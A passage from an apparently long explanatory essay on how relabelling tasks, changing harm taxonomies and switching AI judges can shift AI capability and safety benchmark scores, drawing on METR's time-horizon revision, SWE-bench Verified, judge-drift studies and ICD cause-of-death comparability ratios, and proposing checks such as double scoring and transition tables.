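This is strict stage migration. The higher rates make the model seem more reliable if the tasks are ordinary office work, and more dangerous if they are steps in a cyberattack. A developer that had promised extra safeguards once its model solved 35% of the long attack tasks would now have to introduce them, although the model still solves the same 105 tasks. If the 20 tasks were moved back, both rates would fall and the safeguards would no longer seem necessary.

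METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by how long tasks take humans, but it fits a curve instead of sorting tasks into bins. In January 2026 it revised its tasks and some of their estimated times, and its estimate of the growth rate since 2023 rose noticeably.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

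Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one contractor takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours. If METR has no usable times, someone with relevant expertise estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the lengths in the revised set of tasks come from such estimates.

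METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task. METR runs each model several times on every task and finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less.

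The curve averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A model's horizon can therefore depend heavily on which tasks METR has at a given length and whether it has timed them correctly.

### How a new time changes the horizon

If METR doubled the length of every task, every model's horizon would double too, because the formula depends only on the ratio of task length t to horizon h. The growth trend would stay the same, since the horizons of old and new models would grow by the same factor.

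Changing one task's length has a less obvious effect. For a given slope, the best-fitting curve has to predict as many successes as the model actually achieved, after weighting. If METR relabels a two-hour task as a four-hour task, the curve predicts fewer successes on it, so h has to rise to restore the total. This happens whether or not the model solved the task. (In METR's own method the slope can change as well, so the horizon could occasionally move the other way.)

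Relabelling a task as longer raises the horizon h most for models whose predicted chance of success on it, p, is near 50%, because a small change in the task's length affects h in proportion to p(1 − p). With β at 1, a model with a four-minute horizon has a 0.8% chance on an eight-hour task, so p(1 − p) is about 0.008. A model with a five-hour horizon has a 38% chance, which gives about 0.24. Increasing the estimated lengths of the long tasks would therefore raise the newest models' horizons and barely affect the oldest models', which would look like faster progress.

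ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in human times could affect the results. An error in the same direction on every task, as large as the typical difference between two people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

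ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR's stronger contractors tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the estimated times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Correcting this bias would mainly lengthen the estimates for hard tasks, so it could also change the doubling time.

### The revision of January 2026

METR's original set had 170 tasks. For the revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of how long they take a human, and 13 had both. So 26 existing tasks had new time estimates, and 102 of the 228 tasks were unchanged from the original set.

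METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to run, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
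|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated time horizons fell for the two versions of GPT-4 and rose for the newer models. GPT-5's horizon went from about 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 to about 59 times. METR correctly describes the new estimates as generally within the old confidence intervals, but the estimate for GPT-4 1106 fell just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

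For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% faster progress, because the doubling time is about 20% shorter. The number of doublings per year rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. For models since 2024, the doubling time went from 109 days to 89.

The trend since 2019 hardly changed, with a doubling time of 196 days before and after the revision. But METR hadn't re-estimated GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones for other models. The combined trend starts from the same three points as before, is lower at GPT-4 and ends higher. A straight line through it has almost the same slope as before, although METR notes that it fits slightly less well. The unchanged doubling time is therefore weak evidence that the revision made no difference over the longer period.

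*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, describes the faster estimates of AI progress as the update's most relevant news and puts the current rate at about 10 times a year. That means a doubling roughly every 110 days, which is almost exactly what the old tasks had already shown for models since 2024. The recent speed-up was partly visible before the revision, but the fall in the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 came from measuring largely the same models again.

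METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also notes that 131 days is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but says this comparison is too generous. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the 170 old ones.

### New tasks or new software

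METR ran some models on the same tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect to find out how much of the change came from the software. For three models, it did this with both the old and new task sets, which gives four time horizons per model, all in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
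| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

o3's horizon rose by 25 minutes from the first column to the last. If the software changes first, it accounts for −16 minutes and the tasks for +41. If the tasks change first, they account for +22 and the software for +3. Averaging the two orders, as the symmetric version of Kitagawa's method does, gives +31.5 minutes for the tasks and −6.5 for the software. (METR's main table lists 121 minutes for o3 instead of 119, so the comparison isn't exact.)

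METR concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for o3, but by the same calculation the software accounts for half of GPT-4o's 4.2-minute fall. GPT-4o and o3 were also the two models that did significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks. The horizons are too uncertain to split the changes precisely. GPT-4o's 6.0-minute horizon, for example, has an interval from 2.8 to 12.4 minutes.

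METR ran two other models under both systems, but only on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Neither model's success rate differed significantly between the two systems, so the 34% change in Sonnet 4.5's horizon could be mostly chance. That makes GPT-5's 55% rise less impressive, and METR published no paired runs for GPT-5 or GPT-4 1106, the models whose horizons changed most. The 35% fall for GPT-4 0314 is easier to interpret because METR had run it on the new tasks under the old system before the model was withdrawn, so the change of system can't have caused the fall.

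These paired runs separate the effect of changing the software from the effect of changing the tasks, but they don't separate the effects of the different changes to the tasks. "New tasks" includes the 73 additions, the 15 removals, the new definitions and the new human times. Only the new times are relabelling in the strict sense, because a task with a new definition is a different task. METR published no estimate that changes only the human times.

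The share due to relabelling could be small, since only 13 of the 228 tasks differed only in their time. But it could be large for the best models if those 13 included several long tasks. METR has released the data for both versions, so other researchers could refit the new results with the old times for those 13 tasks. Both fits would use the same runs, so any difference between the two horizons would be a reclassification artifact.

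### How well METR knows the lengths

The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, and their lengths are the least certain. The revision raised the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

The extra tasks made the horizon estimates statistically more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR's method treats each task's length as exactly known, so the interval leaves out any error in the lengths.

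Even measured times can be biased, because METR counts only successful attempts and people who would have needed much longer may give up. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only 61% of human attempts succeeded in HCAST, the collection that supplied all 73 new tasks, and 79 of its 189 tasks had no successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

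There is also a bias in the other direction, because METR's contractors come to each task without background and so probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

In a March 2026 note, METR estimated how far off its task lengths might be. It compared different people's times on the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. So a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours.

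The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so such errors don't cancel out at the top of the range. This is another case of regression to the mean. It probably inflates the strongest models' horizons, because those horizons depend most on the longest tasks.

METR tried two corrections. The first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. For the second, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

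The second correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. For models before Opus 4.5, errors in task length made little difference to the 50% horizons. Correcting them would therefore lower only the latest points and make recent progress look slower, the opposite of what the January revision did.

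### A modelling mistake and a fragile estimate

The March note also explains a mistake that METR had corrected at the beginning of the month. Its software had used regularization, a common technique that in this case penalized steep curves and made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty, with no change to the runs, tasks or human times, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

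The same flattening can happen without a mistake. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the logistic curve shallower. METR tested the effect by counting every task under 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
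| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Leaving out the public ones lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that the difference shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

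METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so all these figures are just about compatible with it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cautions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Opus 4.6 still seems likely to have a longer horizon than Opus 4.5, but a growth rate calculated from that one point could have almost any value.

The estimates are also fragile at the lower end. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

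This may explain why GPT-4 1106's horizon fell so far in January. Both of its estimates, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, are in the flat region, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. Its 57% fall could reflect a smaller change in results than GPT-5's 55% rise, even though it looks like the biggest loss in the table.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, using a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. In the simplest version of this method, a task's difficulty depends only on which models solve it, so revising the estimate of how long a task takes humans can't change any model's score. But the scores are on an arbitrary scale, so they mean much less to most people than "five hours of work".

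### After version 1.1

Soon after METR revised its set of tasks, the best models could already do most of them, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the new set as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks was longer than about 30 hours, so the results could hardly show the task length at which such a model's success rate would fall to 50%.

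On November 20, 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

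Both articles compare this with a doubling time of about four months, which they attribute to METR's original chart. But the original trend, published in March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 for models since 2023. Progress would seem to have almost doubled in speed compared with the seven-month figure, but to have accelerated only slightly compared with the four-month one. Either comparison is sound only if the figures cover the same period and the same models have taken the same tasks.

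The longer tasks were necessary because the old ones couldn't have measured a week-long horizon. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. Tasks that take people 40 hours could be only slightly harder for AI than 20-hour tasks, or far harder. Horizons would then grow quickly or slowly for reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI development.

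The open-ended tasks suggest that the kind of work matters as well as its length. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Horizons would probably fall if METR put many such tasks on the same time scale as its coding tasks, but without them the horizon would describe only work that a program can check.

### Removing faulty tasks

In January METR removed or changed tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or a model could easily pass without doing the work. Removing a faulty task excludes a case from the count rather than relabelling it, and the new score can be both higher and more accurate. But it is hard to tell whether a test has become fairer or only easier.

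OpenAI faced this problem in 2024 with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model tries to fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. A fix passes if the project's code then passes automated tests. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. They looked for descriptions too vague to work from and for tests that would reject a correct fix. About 68% of the tasks failed the review, and OpenAI released 500 of the others as SWE-bench Verified.

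GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. If the 16% also held for the 1,699 reviewed tasks, GPT-4o would have solved about 272 of them. It solved 166 of the 500 that OpenAI kept, so it would have solved about 106 of the other 1,199, or 9%. Some of the discarded tasks were solvable, but GPT-4o did much worse on them, so leaving them out raised its score.

OpenAI checked whether the new set was simply easier. The reviewers had sorted tasks into four bins by their estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The new benchmark had a larger share of quick tasks, which would have raised the score on its own. But a change in the mix can't raise the success rate within a bin, and GPT-4o's rate rose within bins too, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. OpenAI concluded that it had removed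 broken tasks at each level of difficulty, not just hard ones.

This was a good check, because OpenAI used the same time estimates for both versions and no task changed bins. It isn't conclusive, since tasks within a bin still vary in difficulty. If vague descriptions were more common among the harder tasks in the 15-minute to 1-hour bin, removing those tasks would make the bin easier as well as fairer. OpenAI could have tested this by rewriting some of the vague descriptions and running GPT-4o on the tasks again.

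SWE-bench Verified became one of the most widely quoted tests of AI coding, but OpenAI gave up on it after about 18 months. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited still rejected correct solutions despite the earlier review.

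## Comparing the cases and testing for a reclassification effect

As with OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Verified, how much anyone can settle in the seven cases depends on which records people kept.

| Case | What people reclassified | Kind of change | Could the pooled rate move? | Same cases scored both ways? | Outcome independent of the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung and breast cancer | Patients' stages | Strict migration | Only through earlier diagnosis | Yes | Yes, survival |
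| Prostate cancer | Tumour scores | Strict migration | No | Yes | Yes, death |
| MLCommons | Hazards, along with new prompts, judge and grading | Changed items, moved line | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, mental health | Sensitive conversations | Changed items, perhaps a moved line | Yes | No, but two models took the same new tests | Partly, clinicians' ratings |
| Refusals | Partial answers | Moved line | Yes | Yes in some academic studies, not by OpenAI | Partly, reviewers who hadn't seen the policy |
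| Gemini | Responses, through new prompts and a revised judge | Changed items, moved line | Yes | No, but one pair of models has results from both versions | No published figures |
| METR | Task lengths, along with new and removed tasks | Migration along a scale, changed items, exclusion | Yes, because the tasks changed | Partly | Mostly, since programs check the results |

The cancer researchers had the same patients classified under both schemes, and they had dates of death, which did not depend on the scheme. None of the AI cases fully has both kinds of data. METR comes closest because it has released the data for both versions.

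No published AI safety evaluation appears to prove strict migration item by item. A simple proof would sort the same stored responses under an old and a new taxonomy, and show that the safe-response rate rose in both affected categories while the verdicts stayed the same. The absence of such a proof is weak evidence that migration is rare, because developers usually release category rates without the item-level labels that would reveal it.

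The nearest published example involves a change in the threshold for calling a case unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had AI judges classify 200 stored records of AI agents' actions under a strict safety policy and a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one counted "any violation" and the lenient one counted only "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Across five judges, all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

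Half of the records that Weng and colleagues sampled from this benchmark were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark, so a typical sample would probably change less. Still, the individual records show that a new policy can improve a safety score without any change in the agents' behaviour. The verdicts changed, but no record moved from one type of harm to another, so this isn't stage migration.

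### Four tests on the thousand prompts

The results in the thousand-prompt example have at least two explanations. The owners may have relabelled 100 moderate prompts as severe, or they may have replaced that many moderate prompts with new severe ones while the developer improved the system. The table shows the expected results of four tests in each case, assuming the replaced and new prompts are typical of their categories.

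| Test | Prompts relabelled | Prompts replaced and system improved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate on prompts in both versions | 85.0% before, 85.0% after | 83.9% before, 86.4% after |
| Double scoring of stored responses | 100 of 1,000 change category | None of 900 changes category |
| Safe-response rate of the moved prompts | 80%, between 70% and 95% | No moved prompts |
| Split of the change in the pooled rate | +2.55 within categories, −2.55 from the mix | The same |

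The pooled rate on unchanged prompts is a good place to start, because it requires only a list of prompts and a verdict for each on both dates. If every category improves but this rate stays flat, relabelling is the most likely explanation. But the rate can also stay flat because two changes cancel out. If the system handles 40 more prompts, but the judge becomes stricter and fails 40 borderline responses it used to pass, the total number of passes is still 850. If the rate moves, this test can't show whether the system or the judge changed.

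Double scoring applies both versions of the scheme to the same stored responses, so a change in the system can't explain any difference in the scores. Testers don't need to run the model again. *Scoring Workflow*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its Inspect software, explains how to rescore a stored log with a different judge. Double scoring produces a transition table, which is most useful if it also counts the safe responses.

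| Old category | Now moderate | Now severe |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 500 (490 safe) | 100 (80 safe) |
| Severe | 0 | 400 (280 safe) |

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring "taxonomy drift", the share of fixed prompt-response pairs that change category when someone revises the scheme. Drift here is 10%. If another 100 prompts had moved from severe to moderate, drift would have been 20%, but the categories would have kept their original sizes, so a reader checking only the sizes would have missed the changes.

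An AI judge may also give different verdicts on the same question. Weng and colleagues gave each judge the identical question three times and found that its verdicts disagreed in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons, depending on the judge. When they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed, but 6.8% would have changed anyway. Testers should therefore also score the responses twice under the old scheme, and subtract the rate of change between those two runs from the rate of change between the old and new schemes.

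Double scoring can't show which scheme is better, or how a retired system would have responded to new prompts.

The next check, also using the transition table, is whether the moved prompts' safe-response rate is between the two categories' old rates. If prompts moved in only one direction, outsiders can calculate that rate from the published counts. The moderate category lost 100 prompts and 80 safe responses, and the severe category gained the same numbers. If the severe category had gained 85 safe responses instead, at least five verdicts would have had to change, and migration alone couldn't explain the improvement.

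This subtraction fails when cases move in both directions, as they did in stage 4 breast cancer. When cases move among several categories, testers need to calculate the rate separately for each group of cases that moved.

Separating within-category effects from mix effects requires the least data, only the number of prompts and the rate in each category on both dates. An outsider could do the calculation in a few minutes, but the result is the same for both explanations in the example. The categories must also match across the two dates. If the owners have merged two categories, an analyst can combine the old counts first, but if they have split one, nobody can divide its old results without the individual labels.

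### Fixed responses and fixed judges

When a score changes in an ongoing test, testers can check whether the judge or the system caused the change by holding one of them fixed. To check the judge, they periodically have the current judge score a set of anchors, which are old responses with human labels. To check the system, they collect new responses with the same prompts and judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) develops the first approach for companies that monitor their AI products continuously. If the judge's scores on the anchors, which are old responses with human labels, move away from those labels, the shift must come from the judge, because a product update can't alter old responses. In 60 runs with a real switch from one Gemini judge to another, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge every time. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, which also made the product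 look worse, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it was right in all 240 runs with the stricter instructions.

Li also tested a common alternative: comparing the judge with human labels after every new observation and raising an alarm whenever the difference reaches the 5% significance level. This produced false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm, so continuous monitoring needs a method designed for repeated checking.

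The anchors have to reveal a change in the judge quickly, or the monitor will first attribute it to the product. When both alarms go off close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a real decline in the product that happens at the same time. None of Li's tests used safety data.

Changing the AI judge can erase distinctions between cases as well as shift the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three AI judges score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, which testers could largely correct by adjusting the scores. But the newer Mistral model gave 93% of the 300 proposals in the wider pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. If a team had used it to select the top 30%, more than half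 of the selection would have changed. No adjustment could restore the lost distinctions, so Zhang and Yang recommend not using a judge that fails in this way.

The choice of anchors also affects how much stricter one judge appears than another. The newer Gemma model seemed 0.30 standard deviations stricter on 48 anchors, many of them chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. On 220 other proposals the difference was only 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. In a safety test, anchors that consist of flagrant violations and polite refusals would similarly be a poor guide to how the judge handles ordinary borderline responses.

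Testers should include plenty of partial answers among the cases they compare. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* compared AI judges' labels with the author's own on 54 responses, 11 of which the author had labelled partial successes. The judge with the highest overall agreement on task success, 77.8%, matched the more common labels but didn't label a single response "partial". None of the three judges identified more than two of the 11, with or without a description of the expected behaviour. The sample is tiny and one person labelled it, but the result shows why testers should report agreement separately for each label.

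To keep the judge fixed, it's safer to use a model whose weights testers can download, as Zhang and Yang did, because a company can withdraw or alter a model that testers reach over the internet. A fixed judge's errors also stay fixed, and they may affect a new system differently if its outputs are in an unfamiliar style. Old anchors may not cover new types of harm, and they lose their value if developers train on them.

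### An outcome that the taxonomy can't change

In capability testing, the closest equivalent to a patient's date of death is the result of an automated test of whether an AI agent's code works, since that result doesn't depend on the task's length or difficulty label. Safety testers could use confirmed incidents, or the judgments of reviewers who haven't seen the taxonomy.

Testers can use such an outcome only if they record it for all cases, not just those in one category. If they count confirmed incidents only among conversations labelled "severe", relabelling can change that count too.

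Real harm is worth measuring because, as Yu and colleagues point out, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. But incidents are rare and take time to confirm. If a company confirmed 20 serious incidents last year and 10 this year from the same number of conversations, the difference would be only about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The count can also change because more people use the product or learn where to report a problem. An independent outcome is therefore best for checking large claims and may be no help in checking a gain of two or three points.

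### Moving the boundaries on purpose

If a conclusion depends on where the testers drew a line, they can find out by drawing it elsewhere and repeating the analysis. Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts at each of five levels of severity, and an old and a new system give these shares of safe responses:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 98% | 96% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
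| New system | 98% | 96% | 92% | 74% | 64% |

If "severe" means levels 3 to 5, the rate improves from 75% to 76.7% with the new system. If it means levels 4 and 5, the rate falls from 72.5% to 69%, and at level 5 alone it falls from 70% to 64%. A developer that used the widest definition could accurately report better results on severe prompts, even though the system had become worse at the most serious ones.

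*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) repeated its analysis in this way to study whether the software around a model affects its safety. It used a main set of 18 versions and an exploratory set of 384. The main set varied which benchmarks and models to include, and whether to exclude unreadable answers or count them as unsafe. It didn't vary the boundaries between categories, but the method for doing so would be the same.

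*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account of the same research, gives two examples of how much such choices can matter. Detecting refusals by keywords would have created or reversed five findings, because it misclassified long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. When five models answered a set of bias questions in their own words instead of choosing from a list, the share of safe answers rose from 83% to 99.2%.

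To redraw a boundary, testers need finer labels than the published categories, and most safety benchmarks don't grade severity. Testers also have to decide which boundaries are reasonable, ideally before they see the results. A finding that holds in 350 of 384 versions of the analysis isn't 91% likely to be true, because the versions share the same responses and often the same judge. If that judge misgrades partial answers, the error may affect all 384 versions.

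### How death statistics handle a new edition

Even deaths have to be classified when statisticians count them by cause, which they do using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The ICD grew from about 5,000 categories in its ninth edition to about 8,000 in its tenth, which the United States adopted for deaths from 1999 onwards. Without some correction, anyone comparing 1998 with 1999 could have mistaken a change in coding for a real rise or fall in deaths from a particular cause.

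Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, addressed this by classifying the same 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 under both editions. For each cause, they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new edition / deaths under the old edition

The old edition attributed 17,791 of these deaths to septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, and the new one attributed 21,258, a ratio of 1.19. For viral hepatitis, the count fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.83. The final ratios in *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), range from 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.58 for Alzheimer disease. The pneumonia count fell so far because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness, which then becomes the official cause of death.

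To compare the two years, analysts multiply the 1998 rate by the ratio. Suppose the death rate from influenza and pneumonia was 30 per 100,000 in 1998 and 21.5 in 1999. The adjusted 1998 rate is 30 × 0.6974, or 20.9, so the death rate rose by almost 3%, whereas the unadjusted rates show a fall of 28%.

A safety team could use the same method but would need two ratios for each category. A new disease code changes the number of deaths from a cause but not the population, while a new harm taxonomy can change both the number of unsafe responses and the number of prompts. In the thousand-prompt example, the moderate category goes from 30 unsafe responses to 10, a ratio of 0.33, and from 600 prompts to 500, a ratio of 0.83. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.4. Multiplying the old unsafe rate of 5% by 0.4 gives 2%, which is the new rate, so no improvement remains after the adjustment.

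The ratio for unsafe responses may not apply to another system, because its failures could be concentrated in different prompts. CDC similarly warns about applying its ratios to particular age groups, which may die of a different mix of causes. A ratio of 1.00 can also be misleading, as Anderson and colleagues explain, because it may mean that no deaths moved or that equal numbers moved in and out. Only the full transition table can distinguish these two cases. CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation* describes the data file with both sets of codes, which other researchers can use to build such a table.

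The 1996 deaths weren't a random sample. The coding software rejected about 20% of that year's records, and staff coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time for the report. The missing records included many rare causes and complications of surgery. Anderson and colleagues expected little bias for most causes and left out ratios they considered unreliable. A safety team that double-scored only the responses its judge could classify easily would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because difficult responses are the most likely to change category.

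### Correcting with transition probabilities

Stander and Stander propose a correction for when researchers know how often cases move between categories but can't reclassify the new cases themselves. For each old category, they find what share of its cases went to each new category and average the new categories' rates, weighted by those shares. They then compare that average with the old category's rate.

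Under the new breast cancer manual, 79% of the old stage 2 patients stayed in stage 2 and 21% moved to stage 3. Stander and Stander imagine a later group of patients, staged under the new manual, with five-year survival of 85% in stage 2 and 52% in stage 3. Stage 2 survival seems to have risen by 2.1 points from the old rate of 82.9%. But the average of the two new rates, weighted by the 79% and 21% shares, is only about 78.1%, so the corrected result is a fall of 4.8 points.

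The method assumes that patients who move are average members of the stage they join. One way to test this assumption is to apply the method to the original patients' rates under the new manual. The correct result is zero because the patients are the same.

| Stage | Apparent change | Change after the correction | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.2 points | −2.4 points | 0 |
| 3 | +8.4 points | +6.7 points | 0 |
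| 4 | −1.8 points | +0.8 points | 0 |

The correction reduces the error in every stage, but most of the stage 3 error remains, and the errors in stages 2 and 4 change direction. The patients who moved from stage 2 to stage 3 had a survival rate of about 71%, but the method assigns them the stage 3 average of 59%, which makes the old stage 2 group look worse than it was. This 2.4-point error is half the size of the 4.8-point fall in Stander and Stander's example. Their confidence interval for that fall, from 2.8 to 6.8 points, accounts for uncertainty in the old survival rates but not for the assumption that patients who moved had the average survival rate of their new stage.

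The thousand-prompt example has the same problem. Five sixths of the old moderate prompts stayed in that category and one sixth moved to severe, so the corrected moderate rate is 5/6 × 98% + 1/6 × 72%, or 93.7%, but the true rate is 95%. The corrected severe rate is 72% instead of 70%. Combined with the old mix of 60% moderate and 40% severe, these rates still give the correct pooled rate of 85%, because the errors in the two categories cancel out.

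If testers have verdicts for the moved prompts, they can use the actual rate of 80% instead of 72%, and the moderate rate is then exactly 95%. Stander and Stander's method is for cases where those verdicts are missing. It also lets researchers try a range of transition probabilities, including expert estimates, to check whether a conclusion holds. For a safety benchmark, I would treat the result as a rough check and not publish it as a corrected score.

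### Retired models, secret prompts and better categories

The most serious obstacle is that companies retire models, as METR found when it revised its tasks. Testers can avoid part of this problem by storing every response, including whole conversations when an AI model plays the user, so that they can apply a new judge or taxonomy years later. Stored responses don't show how the old model would have handled a new prompt, so developers should run each new test on the outgoing model before they withdraw it.

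Rescoring the responses needn't cost much. Li reports that a call to a strong judge costs about $0.0016. At that price, a single judge could rescore AILuminate's 12,000 responses for about $19. Safety tests often involve longer responses and several judges, but even 20 times that amount would be small compared with the cost of developing a model. Human labels for the anchors would cost far more than the rescoring.

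A developer may need to keep its test prompts confidential, because many harmful prompts are unfit to publish and a public test is easy to train on. It can still publish a transition table, which contains only counts. An outside auditor could then examine the confidential files, confirm that the responses have not changed, and check a random sample of the labels. To make this easier, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the files when it first scores them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the files later.

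A safety team can compare new categories with old ones without freezing its taxonomy. This addresses the strongest objection to such comparisons, which is that the new categories may be better and the comparisons could hold back progress. The ICD has had a new edition roughly every ten years since 1900, and American statisticians have published comparability studies since at least the fifth edition, which they adopted in 1939. A safety team could similarly publish scores under both schemes until every model that readers still compare has a score under the new one.

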